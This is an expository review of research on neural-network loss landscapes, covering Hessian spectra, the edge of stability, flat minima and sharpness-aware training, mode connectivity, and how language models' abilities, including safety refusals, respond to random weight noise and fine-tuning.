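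Multiplying a vector by H repeatedly stretches it most in the sharpest directions. Starting from (1, 1), the valley's Hessian gives (100, 0.01) and then (10,000, 0.0001), which already points almost exactly along a. The Lanczos method keeps all the vectors this produces, makes each perpendicular to the earlier ones, and records how H acts on them in a small matrix, which is m-by-m after m multiplications. The eigenvalues of this matrix are easy to compute, and they approximate the most extreme eigenvalues of H first. Each also has a weight, which estimates the share of H's eigenvalues near it if the starting vector was random. Together, the eigenvalues and weights then give a rough picture of the whole spectrum.

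Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) give a rule of thumb in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* that m multiplications resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. They used 1,200 multiplications on a language model with 150 million weights, not counting its embeddings, and could resolve eigenvalues less than a millionth the size of the largest. Storing the vectors for one saved copy of the model took about 750 gigabytes of memory, spread over 16 processors.

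Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, applied the method to an OpenAI open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They had enough compute for only 10 multiplications, so by the same rule of thumb their plot covers little below a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue. They call the plot only indicative, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows the training data. The plot shows very large negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue marks a direction along which the loss curves downwards, so the model was not at a minimum on the text they used, and some displacements would have improved its predictions.

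Granziol and Juarev also compared two sizes of Pythia. In the 160-million-weight model, separate large eigenvalues appeared only for ε between about 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Within that range, the spectrum of the 1.4-billion-weight model stayed more consistent. They conclude that curvature becomes steadier with scale, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

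Many methods for compressing models treat each layer's curvature separately, as if moving one layer had no effect on the gradient in another. Granziol and Juarev also tested this assumption. They moved all the layers of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model in a random direction and compared the change in each layer's gradient with the change from moving that layer alone. The two changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.31, whereas it would be 1 if the layers were independent. For a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-weight coding model, the average was 0.004. If a displacement moves every layer, measuring the harm from each layer's movement separately and adding the results could therefore give a badly wrong total.

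### From a few outliers to a long slope

The basic picture of the Hessian's spectrum dates from 2016 and 2017, when Levent Sagun and colleagues computed the eigenvalues exactly for networks small enough to allow it. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari et al., 2018) summarises the result as a bulk of many small eigenvalues and a separate group of much larger positive ones. Sagun's group also presented evidence that adding weights to a network only enlarged the bulk, while changing the data changed the large ones. If so, a bigger network trained on the same task mostly gains flat directions.

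Later work on image classifiers found about as many outliers as there are classes. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, credit this finding to earlier papers and explain it. A classifier computes one raw score per class. For each score, Fort and Ganguli looked at the direction in weight space that raises it fastest. They found that this direction was similar for every input, whereas the directions for different scores were almost at right angles. A network with ten classes therefore has ten shared directions. Moving the weights along one of them raises the same score on nearly every input, so the effects add up and the loss changes quickly. In other directions, the effects are specific to single examples and much weaker.

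A language model is also a classifier, with one class per token in its vocabulary. Meterez and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. At small and medium batch sizes (the number of text sequences per training step), the spectrum split at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The directions above the split, about 0.005% of all directions, lay mostly in the last layer, which turns the residual stream into token scores.

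Below the split, the eigenvalues kept falling along a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the part of the Hessian that remains if one treats the model's scores as linear in its weights. For a language model's loss, this matrix is the same as the Fisher matrix, so the exponent describes changes in the model's outputs as well as its loss. A direction ten times further down the list was about nine times flatter. The directions in this tail were spread over all types of layer in proportion to the number of weights in each type.

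As a rough illustration, if a power law with exponent 1 held for all of the model's 168 million weights, embeddings included, the sharpest direction would be about 9 million times as sharp as the average one, compared with 50,000 times in the invented network. Random noise would then be an even poorer guide to the worst direction than that example suggested.

### The edge of stability

Training with a learning rate η can settle in a valley only if the curvature is below 2/η. For a learning rate of 0.01, this limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by −0.5, so the weights cross from one side to the other but get closer to the floor each time. At a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and the weights move farther from the floor with each step.

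Training can reach this border. According to *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues showed in 2018 that training moves into sharper and sharper regions, up to a maximum set by learning rate and batch size, and that its steps are often too long along the sharpest directions. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with the whole dataset in every step and found that the largest eigenvalue rose to about 2/η, then hovered there while the loss continued to fall unevenly. They named this the edge of stability.

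Sharpness stays near the border of stability because exceeding it moves the weights somewhere flatter. Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, show this with the loss L = (θ₁θ₂)², starting from θ₁ = −0.1 and θ₂ = 10. The curvature along θ₁ is 2θ₂² = 200, so the highest stable learning rate is 0.01. At 0.013, θ₁ jumps to 0.16, then to about −0.26, and the swings keep growing. Each step also reduces θ₂, by more as the swings grow. Once θ₂ is below about 8.8, the curvature is below 2/0.013, or 154, and the swings shrink. In a small image classifier, Wang and Roberts saw the sharpest directions rotate gradually as the loss spiked. When they cut the learning rate to a fifth partway through a spike, the directions rotated back.

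The cause of sharpness rising to the border is less clear. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that this rise happens only if the level at which sharpness would stabilise is higher than its starting level and the effective learning rate allows it.

Language models also mostly train near the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation, corrected for negative curvature, and simulated further training at several learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at the real learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one. This pattern disappeared once the learning rate had fallen far enough, and at small batch sizes.

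Meterez and colleagues dispute the finding about small batches. The simulations by Cai and colleagues ran for at most 50 steps. At a small batch size, that covers very little text, and the simulation might end before an instability appears. Meterez and colleagues ran their simulations for a tenth of the training tokens and varied both the batch size and the learning rate. They found training within a factor of two of the border at every batch size, although at small batch sizes the instability came from the randomness of the batches. Their longer runs seem to be the better test, but they cover only one model size.

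The two groups also disagree about negative curvature. Cai and colleagues found that, after the opening phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth the magnitude of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues that matched the positive ones in magnitude at a medium batch size and exceeded them at a large batch size. Both groups measured curvature after the rescaling that Adam applies to each weight. Meterez and colleagues suspect that nearly inactive neurons cause the extreme values, because Adam's rescaling magnifies curvature in directions where gradients are almost always zero.

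Someone who knows only a displacement can use the edge of stability to estimate roughly how much it raises the loss. If the sharpness is 2/η, a displacement of length d along the sharpest direction raises the loss by ½ × d² × 2/η = d²/η. With plain gradient steps and a learning rate of η = 0.01, a displacement of 0.1 raises the loss by 1, which multiplies a language model's perplexity by 2.7. This estimate is hard to apply to a released model. With Adam at its usual momentum setting, the stability threshold is about 38/η and applies to curvature in the rescaled weights. Developers also normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and sharpness then rises by an amount that depends on the schedule.

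### Whether learning happens in the sharp directions

Gur-Ari and colleagues found that soon after training starts, the gradient lies almost entirely in the subspace spanned by the few sharpest directions, with one direction per class. This subspace changed little over hundreds of steps. These findings suggest but do not establish that a network learns by moving in a tiny subspace, and that the rest of a displacement does not contribute to learning.

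Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by deleting part of each training step. They trained three small networks, one on 5,000 handwritten digits, one on 5,000 photographs and one on 1,000 sentences, until over 95% of the gradient's length lay in the sharp directions. They then continued training two copies of each network, keeping only the part of each step in the sharp directions for one copy and only the rest for the other.

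The copies confined to the sharp directions stopped improving, and their loss eventually crept up. The copies that never moved in the sharp directions learned as well as with ordinary training, even though most of each step had been removed. The networks still had more to learn at the switch, since the photograph classifier's training accuracy was about 53%.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a valley in two weights, L = ½(1000x² + y²), where x is the sharp direction. At x = 0.01, y = 0.5, the network is almost on the valley floor but still has to move along y to reach the minimum. The gradient there is (10, 0.5), so its component along x is 99.9% of its length. Steps along x only undo small displacements caused by the random choice of training examples, and new displacements soon replace them. In their small networks, computing each step from the whole dataset removed this noise,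 and the gradient moved almost completely out of the sharp directions. The gradient returned to the sharp directions when they went back to random samples of the data.

Other experiments gave similar results. *BSFA* (2025) changed the length of the steps in each group of directions separately. Changing it in the flat directions markedly affected the speed of learning, while the same change in the sharp directions made little difference. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found that flat-direction steps also accounted for most of the progress when several machines trained copies of a network in parallel. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained networks without steps in the sharp directions from the start. These networks often matched ordinary accuracy. However, training frequently diverged at larger learning rates.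 *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting results by deriving the step sizes at which steps restricted to each group of directions are guaranteed to lower the expected loss.

The deletion experiments all used small networks. Meterez and colleagues provide indirect evidence for a language model. They estimated how much of the remaining loss training could remove along each eigenvector, and found that this amount decreased very slowly across the part of the spectrum they could resolve. With an exponent of 0.15, in the middle of their range for the Gauss–Newton matrix, training along a direction a thousand times further down the list could still remove about a third as much loss. So the flat directions seem to matter in the language model too, and a displacement almost wholly within them could account for something new the model learned.

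Physicists call a model sloppy when a few combinations of its parameters largely determine its predictions and most of the others hardly matter. Work in 2025 on neural networks as sloppy models found that training paths stay within a low-dimensional set of functions. This is compatible with the deletion experiments, which concern directions in weight space, because many different movements of the weights can produce the same few kinds of change in the outputs. Fort and Ganguli discuss a related finding that networks can often learn even when training can move the weights only within a small, random subspace, provided that the subspace passes through a region of above-average curvature.

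### How far a curvature measurement reaches

All of these measurements describe the loss very close to one set of weights. Meterez and colleagues tested how far from those weights a quadratic approximation of the loss stays accurate, by training on the approximation and checking the result on the real model. At small and medium batch sizes, approximations made in the first half of training predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for no more than 0.3% of the training tokens. Approximations made when training was 90% complete stayed that accurate for 8% or more. A curvature measurement on a finished model may therefore be accurate over the distance that late training covers, but this was tested only along the optimiser's path, and edits may move the weights in other directions.

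The measurements also average over one collection of text, and they depend much more on the kind of text than on the amount. Meterez and colleagues got the same spectrum from 10 million tokens as from 100 million. Kalra and colleagues computed training steps for OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of mathematics and ordinary web text, and measured how sharply the loss on various other texts responded. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other tasks. As the share of web text approached 100%, sharpness rose for mathematics and for general knowledge questions. A direction can therefore be flat for one use of a model and sharp for another. The reparametrisation objection of Dinh and colleagues also applies to ordinary Hessian eigenvalues.

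Deleting a single weight can do great harm even where the curvature is almost zero. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−10w)), and training has brought the weight w to 2. The probability is so close to 1 that small changes in w make no visible difference. The curvature of the loss is about 0.0000002, and the quadratic approximation, including the slope term, predicts that setting w to zero will raise the loss by about 0.0000005. Instead, the probability drops to one half and the loss rises by 0.69, more than a million times the prediction. Finding such a weight requires deleting it and running the network.

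## Comparisons of trained networks: flat regions, connected solutions and generalisation

Curvature describes the loss around one trained network. Researchers have long hoped it would also predict generalisation, which is how well the network handles examples outside its training data. According to the flat-minima hypothesis, networks in flat regions generalise better.

One argument for the idea that flatter minima generalise better is that training and test examples differ, so their loss surfaces differ slightly too. Suppose the test surface has the same shape as the training surface, but its lowest point is shifted by 0.1 in some direction. A network at the training minimum then has an extra test loss proportional to the curvature in that direction.

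### Fewer bits for a flat minimum

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) made a different argument, based on the number of bits needed to describe a network. They developed it further in a 1997 journal paper. If a network still works when a weight between −1 and 1 is off by up to 0.1, ten possible values are enough to store that weight, which takes about 3.3 bits. If the network tolerates an error of only 0.001, storing the weight takes a thousand possible values, or about 10 bits. A network at a flat minimum therefore has a shorter description. By the principle of minimum description length, it should also generalise better, because a shorter description has less room for accidental details of the training examples.

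Hochreiter and Schmidhuber imagined a box around the weight vector within which all the weights can move at once without the training error exceeding a set limit. If weight i can move by Δwᵢ either way, the description length is −Σ log Δwᵢ, and their method minimises the training error plus a multiple of this length. As *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out, they did not think flatness alone was enough. They also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for each weight, meaning that moving any weight to its limit changes the outputs by the same amount.

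They tested the method on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest achievable error rate was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this minimum, while ten networks trained for flatness were at most 0.25 points above it. But the method also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the improvement may have come from using a smaller network.

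### Small and large batches

The hypothesis drew wide attention after *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) used it to explain why networks trained with large batches often did worse on test data. Large batches let many processors share the work of each training step. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches containing a tenth of the training data. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly with both batch sizes.

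To measure sharpness, they let each weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the combination of changes that raised the loss most. They expressed the rise as a percentage of 1 plus the original loss.

| Network and task | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, speech sounds | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
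| Shallow convolutional, photographs in 10 classes | 80.0% / 77.3% | 29 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, photographs in 10 classes | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, photographs in 100 classes | 49.6% / 46.5% | 30 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, photographs in 100 classes | 63.1% / 57.8% | 13 / 422 |

Training with large batches gave a sharper and less accurate network in all six cases, but the size of the difference in sharpness does little to predict the size of the difference in accuracy. On handwritten digits, sharpness rose about 170-fold while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Even the sharp solutions were flat in most directions, with the loss rising steeply in only about 5% of the space.

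The small-batch networks also ended 3 to 10 times farther from their starting weights, so the networks that moved farther were the ones that ended in flatter regions and had better test results.

Keskar and colleagues found that sharp networks can also be accurate. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images, the deep large-batch network still had a sharpness of 469, but its accuracy on the ten-class photographs was 90.3%, compared with 89.8% with small batches.

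Other researchers attributed the accuracy gap to the number of training steps. The ten-class set has 50,000 photographs, so one pass through it takes 196 steps with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) studied this problem, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adjusting the number of steps can close the gap completely. The survey also describes training on ImageNet, a much larger photograph set, with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy. This required raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and increasing it gradually at the start of training. The effect of batch size on accuracy therefore depends partly on other training settings, so Keskar's comparison can't isolate the effect of sharpness.

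### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method from 2021 that aims for flat regions directly. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, describe it as finding the nearby change of weights that raises the loss most, then minimising the loss there. In practice, a training step usually goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
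2. Move a small fixed distance uphill along it.
3. Compute the gradient at this displaced point.
4. Return to the original weights and use the displaced gradient for an ordinary downhill step.

The earlier two-weight network, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², shows how this favours flat regions. Suppose training crosses back and forth over the curve of perfect fits near (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is about 100. With an uphill move of 0.05, a SAM step from (10, 0.101) lowers w₁ by 0.077 times the learning rate, while a step from (10, 0.099) raises it by only 0.025 times the learning rate. On balance w₁ falls, and the network drifts along the curve towards its flattest point, (1, 1). Ordinary gradient steps from the same two points almost cancel.

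SAM has improved test accuracy on many image tasks. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) extends it to reinforcement learning for language models and reports that it reduces training's tendency to concentrate probability on too few answers. These results support using SAM, but they don't establish that flatness causes the improvement. In the toy network, SAM lowers the sharpness without changing the function the network computes, so generalisation cannot improve.

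Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does not always produce flatter networks, although papers such as *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) present it as a penalty on sharpness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared image classifiers trained with and without SAM, using the same starting weights and order of examples. It tested altered training images and a penalty on large weights, two other common aids to generalisation, in the same way. All three often led to sharper networks, even by measures that rescaling whole layers cannot change. The sharper networks were often more accurate on test data and more robust to corrupted images, and their predictions agreed more often across separate runs.

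Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects the function a network has to learn. They trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles, then moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. When the gap is narrow, a smaller change in the weights can push the decision boundary across a data point. Scrambling some of the labels produced far sharper networks that generalised poorly. High sharpness can therefore come from memorised errors or from a fine distinction learned correctly.

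### Sharpness and test error across many networks

A broader test of the hypothesis is to check whether the flatter networks in a large collection have lower test error. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large 2020 study by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, which compared networks trained on small image datasets and found that sharpness measures correlated with generalisation better than the other candidate measures did.

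*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* repeated the test on newer networks with adaptive sharpness, which adjusts for the size of each weight. It measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper of any two networks always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error. If flatter networks generalise better, the correlation should be clearly positive.

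- For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, sharpness did not predict ImageNet error. On unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, the flatter versions did worse.
- For 50 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

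These networks differ from Jiang's in size, design and data, so the researchers also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on the ten-class photographs that Keskar and colleagues had used. Among convolutional networks trained with the same image alterations, flatter ones tended to have lower test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers first put the networks' raw scores on a common scale. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

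The learning rate helps to explain the reversals, since higher learning rates led to flatter networks. A high rate can help a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning CLIP it overwrites features learned from a much larger and more varied dataset, so the flatter versions do worse on sketches. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also found that flatter fine-tuned CLIP models did worse on unfamiliar images. Sharpness measured layer by layer better predicted how well blends of the original and fine-tuned weights performed.

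The best measure of sharpness also depends on the data. *A Modern Look* shows this with a simple linear predictor in which each input's coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. A small sum is a good sign when the true rule uses only a few inputs, but a small maximum is more informative when the rule uses all the inputs about equally.

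*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* reports that the optimiser also affects the correlation, which is weaker with Adam than with plain gradient steps. It proposes measuring a function's volume instead, the probability that randomly drawn weights compute that function. In the paper's image experiments, volume predicted test error more reliably than flatness. Volume counts every weight vector that computes the function, so rescaling one network cannot change it.

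### More data can lead to sharper solutions

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) examined how the amount of training data affects which minima training finds. They trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 images of handwritten digits, then compared the networks using the loss on the same 60 images. They moved each network's weights in each of 500 random directions until the loss reached 0.1, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding low-loss region.

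The networks trained on 60 images had the largest regions but generalised worst. In one design, test accuracy was 67.5% after training on 60 images and 97.7% after training on 60,000. Both kinds of network fit the 60 images, but the gap in accuracy means they disagree on at least 30% of the test images.

Networks like those trained on 60,000 images therefore also solve the 60-image problem, but training on 60 images does not find them. Fan and colleagues argue that the regions around these solutions are too small. Halving a region's width in every direction halves its volume once for every weight, so modest differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. More data adds constraints that shrink or eliminate the large regions, leaving the regions around solutions that generalise well as the largest.

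For the digit networks, the distance to the edge of the region fell roughly as the number of training images to the power −0.18. Training on a thousand times as much data cut the distance to about 28% of its original value. In a network with just 1,000 weights, that would reduce the region's volume by a factor of about 10⁵⁵⁰.

The volume account does not fit every task. On modular arithmetic and on points arranged in a spiral, training on larger datasets sometimes ended in a smaller region even though larger ones would also have fitted the data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may have more total volume than a few large ones, but they did not count them. In the arithmetic task, the region shrank steadily during long training, while test accuracy first stayed flat and then rose sharply.

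Fan and colleagues' estimates depend on random directions and are dominated by the longest distance found, so they give little information about the worst direction. Still, they found the expected link between flatness and accuracy when they kept the data fixed. SAM and small batches led to larger regions and better test accuracy, and adding wrongly labelled examples led to smaller regions.

The flat-minima hypothesis is now best supported by comparisons of networks trained on the same data with similar methods. Omae and colleagues still call it influential, and researchers keep developing training methods based on it. But sharpness is unreliable for comparing networks that differ in training data, design or learning rate, as released models often do.

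### Joining two solutions by a path

Flatness describes how the loss behaves around a single network. To study mode connectivity, researchers train two networks separately and look for a path through weight space that joins them without the loss rising much. The loss often rises too much along a straight line. In the two-weight network, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss, but their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), has a loss of about 300. The curve w₁w₂ = 1 also joins the two points, and the loss is zero everywhere on it.

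Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues, in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021), searched for such paths with the curve

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ + 2t(1 − t)φ + t²θ′,

where θ and θ′ are the two trained networks and t runs from 0 to 1. They trained only the middle point φ, to make the average loss along the curve as low as possible. Two networks are well connected if the loss on this curve stays close to the average loss of its ends.

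Networks on a low-loss path can compute different functions, unlike those on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which all compute the same one. Suppose a model predicts ax₁ + bx₂, and its only training example is x₁ = x₂ = 1 with the correct answer 1. The weights (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit this example, as does every point on the line between them. But for the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the prediction falls from 1 to 0 as the weights move from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

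Yang and colleagues found similar cases in real networks. They trained thousands of networks, varying the width, the batch size and the data, and used a measure similar to a correlation to compare the outputs of separately trained networks. Some settings produced flat, well-connected networks whose outputs were less similar to one another than in other flat, well-connected settings. If the networks at the two ends of a path have different outputs, the function must change somewhere along the path, even if the loss does not. Yang and colleagues compared only the ends, so their results do not show where the change happens.

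Two groups of networks had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues, but the group whose members were poorly connected, with high loss barriers between them, had lower test accuracy. Accuracy was highest when networks lay in flat regions, were well connected and produced similar outputs.

### Equal predictions and equal scores

The earlier example of near-identical predictions across high barriers came from *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. Its 50 models are small transformers that sort elliptic curves, objects from number theory, into two classes. For each of the 1,225 pairs of models, the researchers tested points on the straight line between the two weight vectors and recorded the lowest accuracy. These minimums averaged about 44%, worse than guessing, although the original models were about 99% accurate. The worst point was right only 11% of the time, so it still separated the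 classes but mostly swapped their labels.

These barriers are drops in accuracy along straight lines, so they do not rule out curved paths of low loss. The researchers also blended the networks without first matching their neurons, so a different ordering of the same units could be enough to create a barrier.

Two classifiers that are each about 99.1% accurate must agree on at least 98.2% of a two-class test, so the average agreement of 99.2% is only one percentage point above the minimum. This level of agreement still means that a typical pair shares about half of its mistakes, far more than chance would produce. However, 60% of the test curves had an exact duplicate in the training data, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement on unfamiliar curves. Within those limits, separately trained networks can make nearly the same predictions even when every blend path between them crosses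 a high barrier, so neither distance nor a barrier is enough to infer that two networks behave differently.

Models with equal scores can also behave differently. The BERT models in *A Modern Look* came from a set of 100 that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same sentence pairs, changing only the random seed. The models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all scored about the same on new pairs of the same kind. On one group of pairs from HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so the models at the two extremes must have answered at least half of those pairs differently.

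## Experiments that disturb every weight at once

Separately trained networks differ in many ways besides the distance between their weights. A more controlled experiment is to move the weights of one trained network by a known amount and test the network again.

### Noise of growing size

Chen and colleagues, whose smoothing bound appeared earlier, ran this experiment on three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight model from Mistral. They chose a random direction by drawing a number from a bell curve for every weight, then moved the weights along it in steps. A noise scale of 0.001 changes a typical weight by about 0.001. At each step they tested each model on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and safe responses to harmful requests.

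The scores barely changed up to a certain noise scale, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to a noise scale of 0.001, and its scores of 0.84 in mathematics and 0.76 in general knowledge held steady up to 0.0015. Its programming score fell.

| Noise scale | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
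| Programming score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

Noise at a scale of 0.004 displaces the weights by a distance of about 350, and the model still solves most of the programming problems. It solves none when the scale reaches 0.006. The score drops by 0.14 before this collapse, so the floor of the basin is not quite flat.

The width of a basin varies by ability and by model. In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the programming basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, safety was much more fragile than general knowledge. Models that also read images had basins too, and these were widest for recognising text in a picture and narrower for reasoning about charts.

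Basins are also wider in larger models. Of six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and its scores declined smoothly from the start. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

Chen and colleagues plotted only one random direction per model because others gave nearly identical curves. To check this, they sampled many directions, counted how many left the score exactly the same, and calculated the lowest true share of these flat directions that could plausibly have produced that count. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety test, they report 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are flat at a noise scale of 0.01. At 0.02, that lower bound is 65%.

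The scale of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The same model's safety score stayed exactly the same only up to 0.001 in the step-by-step experiment, its programming score had fallen to zero by 0.006, and the description of the poll gives a range of 0 to 0.003. The poll is good evidence that most directions are flat at some modest scale, but that scale may not be 0.01.

Sampling also can't rule out rare exceptions. Even if all 100,000 samples Chen and colleagues planned for had passed, up to 0.005% of directions could still, at the same level of confidence, be harmful.

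### Flat scores over a smooth loss

The basin's flat floor appears only in pass/fail scores. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood, the probability a model gives to the correct text, it changed smoothly with the noise. They think this explains why an earlier study that used likelihood found a gradual decline and no basin.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and the best wrong answer 0.05, and noise changes these to 0.60 and 0.30. The loss on that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51. But if the model always picks the most probable answer, its score doesn't change until the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.

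Chen and colleagues' results for a 127-million-weight model show how the loss responds to noise in the weights. The last column below extrapolates from the rise in loss at a noise scale of 0.010, using the quadratic formula, under which doubling the noise quadruples the rise.

| Noise scale | Loss | Rise in loss | Rise by the quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
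| 0.010 | 3.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 3.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 4.62 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 6.08 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 4.36 | 0.98 |

The quadratic formula is accurate for small noise but greatly underestimates the effect of larger noise. At the largest noise scale, the model's perplexity rose from 21 to about 1,650. A curvature measurement at the original weights would not have predicted this increase.

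Chen and colleagues argue that basins are more than a side effect of pass/fail scoring. They gave one harmful request to Qwen2.5-7B and to nine noisy copies of it, always taking the most probable next token so that only the noise could change the reply. The copies all refused, but they worded their replies differently, and some added an offer of harmless help. Although the test used only one request, the result fits the idea that the noise changed the wording but not the decision to refuse. The functional distance between the original and its copies was therefore not zero, even though their safety scores were identical.

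### The worst direction and the directions of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also used optimisation to look for the direction that does the most damage, keeping the displacement the same length as the random one. Along this direction, all the abilities of all three models failed at the smallest step they tried, and the failure curves coincide exactly. The experiment therefore gives only an upper limit on the distance at which the damage begins.

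This fits the earlier calculation for a network with many weights, where the worst displacement did far more damage than a random one of the same length. A wide basin is therefore no evidence that a model can withstand a deliberately chosen displacement.

Fine-tuning also moves the weights in a non-random direction, though not one chosen to do damage. To compare it with noise, Chen and colleagues took the displacement between Qwen2.5-7B and a fine-tuned version, scaled it to the length of the noise vector, and tested the model at points along that line. The basin along the direction towards the developer's own long-context version, which was trained on data similar to the original's, looked much like the basin along a random direction. The basin was narrower and had steeper sides along the direction produced by one pass through Alpaca, a set of instruction-following examples. A brief harmful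 fine-tune removed the model's safety behaviour while its other scores held.

Chen and colleagues count a fine-tuned model as inside the basin if fine-tuning moved the weights less far than the noise the model tolerates, which moves them about 251. By this measure the Alpaca fine-tune is deep inside, because it moved the weights only 3.14 at the higher of two learning rates. But the noise has a scale of 0.003, so it moves the weights only about 0.003 along any one direction. The Alpaca fine-tune moved them about a thousand times farther along its own direction, so the noise test could not have shown how the model behaves that far along it.

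They also argue that random noise should put an upper limit on the harm from ordinary fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve a model and noise is random. Their own figures for the 127-million-weight model contradict this when the two displacements are equally long. A noise vector of length 56 raised the loss on the original kind of text from 3.05 to 3.07. Moving the weights just 0.56 in the direction of fine-tuning on a different collection of web text raised it to 3.51.

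Tolerance of noise still partly predicts tolerance of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained another model of the same size to withstand noise by computing each gradient at randomly disturbed weights. At the largest noise scale, this model's loss was 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model. At the farthest point along the web-text direction, the noise-trained model's loss was 6.69, compared with 8.53 for the ordinary model. However, a third model, trained with mild random changes to its internal activity, withstood noise better than the ordinary model but degraded more at every distance along the same fine-tuning direction.

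### Whether longer training makes a model more fragile

Chen and colleagues found that the basin of the 127-million-weight model widened throughout its training. They suggest that continuing to train a model after its loss has mostly stopped improving might protect it from damage in later fine-tuning.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, saved at different points in its training. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, but after the same instruction tuning it was about 2% worse on several standard tests and up to 3% worse at following instructions.

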